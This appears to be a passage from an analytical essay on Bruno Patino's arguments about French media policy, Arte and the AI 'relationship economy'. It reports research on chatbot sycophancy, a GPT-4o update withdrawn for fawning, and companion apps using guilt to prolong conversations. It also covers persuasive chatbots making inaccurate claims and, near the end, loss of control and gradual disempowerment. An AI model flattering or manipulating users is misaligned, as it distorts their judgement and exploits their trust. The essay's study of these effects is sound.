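Under a collective licence, one organisation negotiates for many publishers and shares out the income. That would mostly help smaller titles. *Le Monde* was able to sign its own agreement with OpenAI in March 2024, but a local weekly has little to bargain with. The committee also raised the possibility of a statutory licence, where the law permits the use in return for payment. French radio stations play recorded music on this basis. Every publisher would get something, but none could refuse, even if it thought chatbots were destroying its business.

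The committee's other measures suit AI services less well. A levy on advertising raises nothing from a chatbot funded by subscriptions. A duty to display news fairly makes sense for a list of results or a feed but is hard to apply to a single written answer. The committee noticed part of the problem and called for further thought about pluralism in voice assistants and immersive interfaces, but it didn't propose a rule.

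### What became of the proposals

Political conditions were poor from the start. Macron had dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and no party had a majority when the committee reported. That month, the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Etats Généraux de l'Information* (2024) praised the process but cautioned that its practical effect was not yet clear.

In December 2025 the culture minister, Rachida Dati, told the Assembly that a bill included all the conclusions Patino had presented. She said that the Conseil d'État had just returned it and that ministers would discuss it very soon. Taillé-Polian replied that she had been hearing "very soon" for months. Dati's claim that the bill included all of Patino's conclusions was overstated, because six of the 15 proposals depended on European action, and a French bill cannot amend the EU treaty or the Digital Markets Act.

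Senator Sylvie Robert told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that some of the committee's conclusions might be added to her own bill on media independence. She also co-wrote, with two others, the July 2026 Senate report, whose 56 recommendations show how much remained to be done. Lafon and colleagues did not expect the bill adapting French law to the European Media Freedom Act, which protects news media from arbitrary removal by platforms, before autumn 2026. France had acted on abusive lawsuits against journalists only through a decree limited to civil cases, although most such suits are criminal complaints for defamation.

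Several of the committee's ideas reappear among the senators' 56 proposals. The senators want advertisers to disclose their spending on news media, and would consider compulsion if disclosure fails. They also want video platforms such as YouTube to feature services of general interest prominently, a European counterpart to Viginum, and more media education. But they don't recommend a levy on digital advertising or a right to choose one's algorithm. For new money, they propose a press fund financed by fines from the privacy and broadcasting regulators, so its income would depend on how often companies break the rules.

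The senators go further on AI than the committee did. They want AI services to have all the duties that EU law places on very large platforms, and they support legislation to make AI companies pay for protected work. They would also hold platforms and model providers editorially responsible for how they configure their algorithms, which is arguably closer to the "algorithmic responsibility" Patino called for in 2022 than anything his own committee proposed.

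### Withdrawal, self-interest and Arte

The librarian Syren made his complaint about personal withdrawal and unused professional experience in August 2024, a few weeks before the committee reported. None of the committee's 15 proposals involves switching off phones, and the first promotes media education, which Syren had found missing from the 2019 book. His complaint therefore applies to *Submersion* but not to all the remedies Patino has backed.

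The other objection is that Patino stands to gain if politicians see public media as the answer to the platforms, because Arte, the broadcaster he runs, is funded almost entirely by public money. According to the Sénat's *PLF 2026* (2025), an opinion on the 2026 budget bill, the bill cuts funding for public broadcasting by €71 million, mostly from France Télévisions, but keeps Arte's grant level. Nothing suggests that his advocacy explains Arte's treatment, since the bill also spares the two other international broadcasters, France Médias Monde and TV5 Monde.

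His official work weakens the objection, because none of the committee's 15 proposals gives public broadcasters more money. The levy and the lower social charges would help any news organisation that employs journalists, including private newspapers that compete with public media for readers. The objection has more force against his own 2022 argument for social networks run by public broadcasters. Even there, an interest in the outcome is only a reason to ask for evidence, and some evidence exists. According to Lafon and colleagues, public channels supply more than 40 per cent of the news on French television and radio.

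Arte itself is a partial answer, because it sells no advertising slots and so earns nothing when a viewer stays for another hour. It can also pay for long documentaries that an advertiser might not support. Patino wants this kind of incentive. But Arte still needs an audience to justify its grant, and it relies on the big social networks to reach people. Documentaries also can't replace a reporter who attends the local council every week. Public funding makes Arte dependent on parliament, which votes on the money each year. Arte escaped the latest cut, but the total for public broadcasting had already fallen by €78 million the year before.

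## Does he think AI extends the attention economy or replaces it?

In *Le Temps de l'obsolescence humaine*, Patino argues that AI companies have begun to compete for something other than users' time. He calls the new system the relationship economy ("économie de la relation"), in which a service prospers by giving each user personal help with thinking, deciding and acting. A levy on digital advertising works for the older system, in which platforms earn their money by selling users' time.

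In Urteaga's account of the book, Patino still calls the attention economy all-powerful. The attention economy and AI both seem to belong to what he calls the data economy, the business of collecting information about people and making money from it. On this reading, AI extends the collection of data but changes what companies try to get from their users.

### Access, propagation, interweaving

Patino divides the digital revolution into three phases. The first, access, began in 1989, when Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web. Anyone could then copy and exchange texts, sounds and images, usually for free, and companies mainly sold connections and equipment. This phase harmed institutions. Print had kept texts stable, given authors authority and sustained libraries, universities and academies. On the web everyone published on the same level, so these institutions lost some of their authority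 and stopped being the main suppliers of knowledge.

Propagation began with the iPhone in 2007, which kept people constantly connected. Social networks drew them into what Patino calls an endless circular conversation of liking, sharing and commenting, and sold the time they spent there to advertisers. He writes that people spend over 18 hours a week on social networks and almost half their waking hours in front of screens. He blames this business model for dependence, worse mental health, fewer face-to-face relationships and polarisation.

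An American experiment supports part of this. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, and their political views became less polarised. But their well-being improved only slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news.

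The interweaving phase begins with ChatGPT in 2022. AI mixes synthetic content with human work, and it is now also part of how people think. Patino describes young people who use ChatGPT to get their news, study and work, and who ask its advice before making decisions about their private lives and careers. The product in this phase is personal help, and he fears, among other harms, that people will stop taking responsibility for their choices. The phases overlap, since the same person may ask ChatGPT for advice and then scroll through Instagram.

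### What AI companies want from users

While social media companies want users to stay, chatbot companies, in Patino's account, want people to choose them over their rivals, and the easiest way is to tell people what they want to hear. According to Urteaga, Patino writes that chatbots aren't trying to be our friends, although they give the impression that our happiness matters to them.

Flattery can arise in AI models without anyone planning it, much as outrage spreads on social networks. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it fawned on users. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

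Patino also thinks that chatbots answer a loneliness that earlier technology helped to create. He cites a 2024 Harvard study in which 24 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 reported serious loneliness. The same survey found a higher rate, 29 per cent, among people aged 30 to 44, so growing up with a smartphone can't be the whole explanation. Most respondents named technology as a cause of loneliness in the country, but their opinion doesn't prove that it is one.

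His most extreme example is Rememory, a service that sells a relationship with a dead relative through a realistic avatar made from photographs or recordings. According to Urteaga, Patino thinks talking to the dead in this way makes mourning difficult or even impossible.

Chatbots can also make money differently from social networks, which earn more from each extra hour of use. A chatbot subscriber pays the same however long the conversation lasts, and the company has to pay for the computing power used in every answer. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. A company that relies on subscriptions needs people to renew, so it has a reason to make its chatbot useful, but also hard to leave. For example, someone who has told one chatbot about her job, health and family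 for a year would have to start again with another.

### Flattery and loneliness

The evidence on flattery supports Patino well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. That preference creates the commercial incentive Patino describes. Newer models may flatter less than those tested in 2025.

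AI's effect on loneliness is harder to judge. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI companion temporarily made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. A short-term benefit is compatible with Patino's argument, because people would be unlikely to return to a service that immediately made them feel worse.

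In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang et al., 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

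This is weaker support for Patino than it seems, because the researchers assigned the format and topic but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum. Lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. For example, participants assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their topics freely.

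Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the relationship economy itself, in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and studied 3,532 people in trials lasting up to a month. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet they showed growing signs of attachment and wanted more AI companionship in future. A month of regular use brought no clear benefit to their psychological or social health. The growing desire for companionship despite declining enjoyment is close to what Patino fears, and is better evidence for his view than the correlation with heavy use.

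Patino's description of people who ask for advice fits ordinary use of ChatGPT much better than his account of loneliness does. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, classified about a million conversations. Only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, while practical guidance was one of the largest categories. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure for emotional use, however, and the study left out specialised companion apps.

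### From the crowd to the private conversation

Social networks distorted political quarrels but made them visible. Only the user sees a chatbot's answers, so nobody else can correct a false one, and journalists can't see what millions of people are being told. Patino had a similar worry in 2022 about the private Facebook groups of the Yellow Vests, but their members could at least argue with one another.

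In an August report on capitalism and loneliness, the Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026), a French think tank, argues that citizens agree on common aims by meeting and negotiating every day. It says isolation destroys their ability to resist together and makes them want to join movements that turn their distress into mobilisation. The report attributes isolation to the whole system of production and consumption, a broader cause than the digital companies Patino blames.

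If chatbots flatter, private conversations with them could keep polarising people even after the public shouting has stopped. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of flattering chatbots with 3,285 participants and four political topics. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering one and thought it was unbiased.

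Chatbots can also change minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, most of which were instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was about 40 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points, but nearly 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate.

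This shows that private conversation can be a powerful political tool, but it fits poorly with the idea that the influence comes from a relationship. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false. However, the participants had no long history with the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether months of trust would add to its influence. The researchers also paid them to take part, and few people may choose to argue with a machine about politics outside a laboratory.

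The same power can help to restore shared facts. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which they had instructed to argue against it. The participants' belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A private conversation with a chatbot therefore doesn't have to separate people from shared facts. Much depends on what the company running the chatbot has trained or told it to do.

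### If chatbots carry advertising

An obvious objection to Patino's distinction is that the relationship economy may differ from the attention economy only in having a better interface, if longer conversations leave room for more advertisements and produce more data. In December 2025, Meta started using conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the European Union. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for people on the free version and the cheapest subscription.

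The answer depends partly on what advertisers buy. Search advertising has never depended on long visits, since Google earns money when someone looks for a plumber, clicks on an advertisement and leaves. Patino's account of the attention economy always fitted Facebook better than search. An advertisement beside a chatbot's advice works more like a search advertisement, but the company running the chatbot may also know the user's budget, worries and plans. It can charge advertisers for access to a person who trusts the service and is about to make a decision.

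Commissions on sales fit his theory even better. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans buy some products inside ChatGPT and charging the merchant a fee on each sale. OpenAI earns that fee when a user acts on a suggestion, however long the conversation lasted.

When OpenAI announced the advertisements, it said that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. If it keeps to this, Patino can point to a real difference. But other companies do want users' time. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and in experiments these tactics made people continue up to 14 times as long as they otherwise would have. The apps use a relationship to capture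 attention, so the two economies are less separate than Patino's phases suggest.

### Consent and the human brain

Rebecca Fitoussi interviewed Patino on Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, in September 2026. According to Nicolle, she asked whether technology companies alone were responsible for users' gradual enslavement or whether users shared the blame. Patino said in the interview that AIs isolate people by constantly accompanying them. This suggests why users might not notice the harm, since a person who always has someone to talk to doesn't feel alone and has less reason to ring a friend.

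In 2022 Patino defended users by saying that platforms pushed them towards something they did not want. That defence is weaker for chatbots, because people ask for the help and often value it. A better defence is that users' consent is poorly informed. Participants in the flattery experiments preferred answers that made them more one-sided, and they did not recognise the bias. But Urteaga lists the loss of personal responsibility among the book's concerns, and people can only lose a responsibility they had. So under Patino's argument, users still have some duty to decide for themselves, even if the companies make it easy not to.

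Public Sénat's *Bruno Patino, penser l'Intelligence artificielle* (2026) introduces the same broadcast by asking why it is urgent to "sacraliser le cerveau humain" (treat the human brain as sacred). The phrase is the channel's, but it matches a warning in the book that data collection now reaches people's heart rates, health, desires and thoughts. One legal model is Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment, which protects brain activity and the data it yields. Such a law helps against devices that read brain signals but does little about chatbots, because users type in their thoughts themselves.

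Patino asks more broadly what becomes of human nature when people dream of immortality, try to augment themselves and rely on machines to think. An April 2026 podcast with him was titled *L'IA transforme-t-elle notre humanité ?* ("Is AI transforming our humanity?"). Urteaga calls such questions essential and dizzying. They are much harder to test than the claims about flattery or loneliness.

### Coalition

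Patino took the idea to the media industry on 16 March 2026, when he opened a conference at Copenhagen's documentary festival. CPH:DOX's *Opening Keynote by Bruno Patino* (2026) promised a new vision for European public media in 20 minutes. According to the headline of Briefly's *Arte President Bruno Patino Issues Industry-Wide Alert*, a digest of a report in the trade magazine *Variety*, he said that AI has pushed the industry into a relationship economy and that the only way forward is "coalition". The digest also quotes a forecast that societies will largely have lost their "shared commons" by 2030. Shepherd (2026), in *CPH:DOX SUMMIT 2026 TAKE AWAYS*, explains that this prediction came from the AI model Claude and that the organisers had used it to open the event.

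His practical proposal was "Arteplus Europe", a multilingual streaming platform that would build on Arte's network of 14 public broadcasters. According to Documentary's *My Desirable Friends* (2026), he said he did not want a "European Netflix" and that the platform would connect national broadcasters without competing with them. The Danish producer Andreas Dalsgaard liked the idea and wondered why nobody had done it ten or twenty years earlier. But he pointed out that producers finance documentaries by selling the rights country by country, so each additional country Arte takes leaves them one fewer to sell.

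The platform would give people in different countries the same films to talk about, which is a reasonable response to the loss of common experience, but it would not offer the personal advice that draws people to chatbots. Shepherd, an executive at Think-Film, comes closer to an alternative when she gives "relationship economy" a hopeful meaning. She expects people tired of synthetic content to want real relationships, and sees watching films together as a way to rebuild them. Going to the cinema still wouldn't replace the help people seek from chatbots with things like a tax form or a quarrel at work.

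### Dependence and loss of control

Public Sénat speaks of a risk that machines will enslave humanity, but the questions that follow are about whether AI advice decides people's daily choices and whether they consent to it. The talk of enslavement sounds like a warning about loss of control, which researchers usually take to mean that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they can't stop or correct it. Neither Urteaga's review nor the channel's presentation attributes that concern to Patino. Both present him as worried about dependence, isolation and manipulation, which can all happen when a chatbot works as its owner wants.

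*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling, because institutions that no longer need human work or participation would have less reason to serve human interests. Patino similarly describes people handing their decisions to machines, but he mostly blames the companies' business model. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push even well-meaning institutions to rely on AI, so a chatbot that never flattered anyone would not solve the problem.
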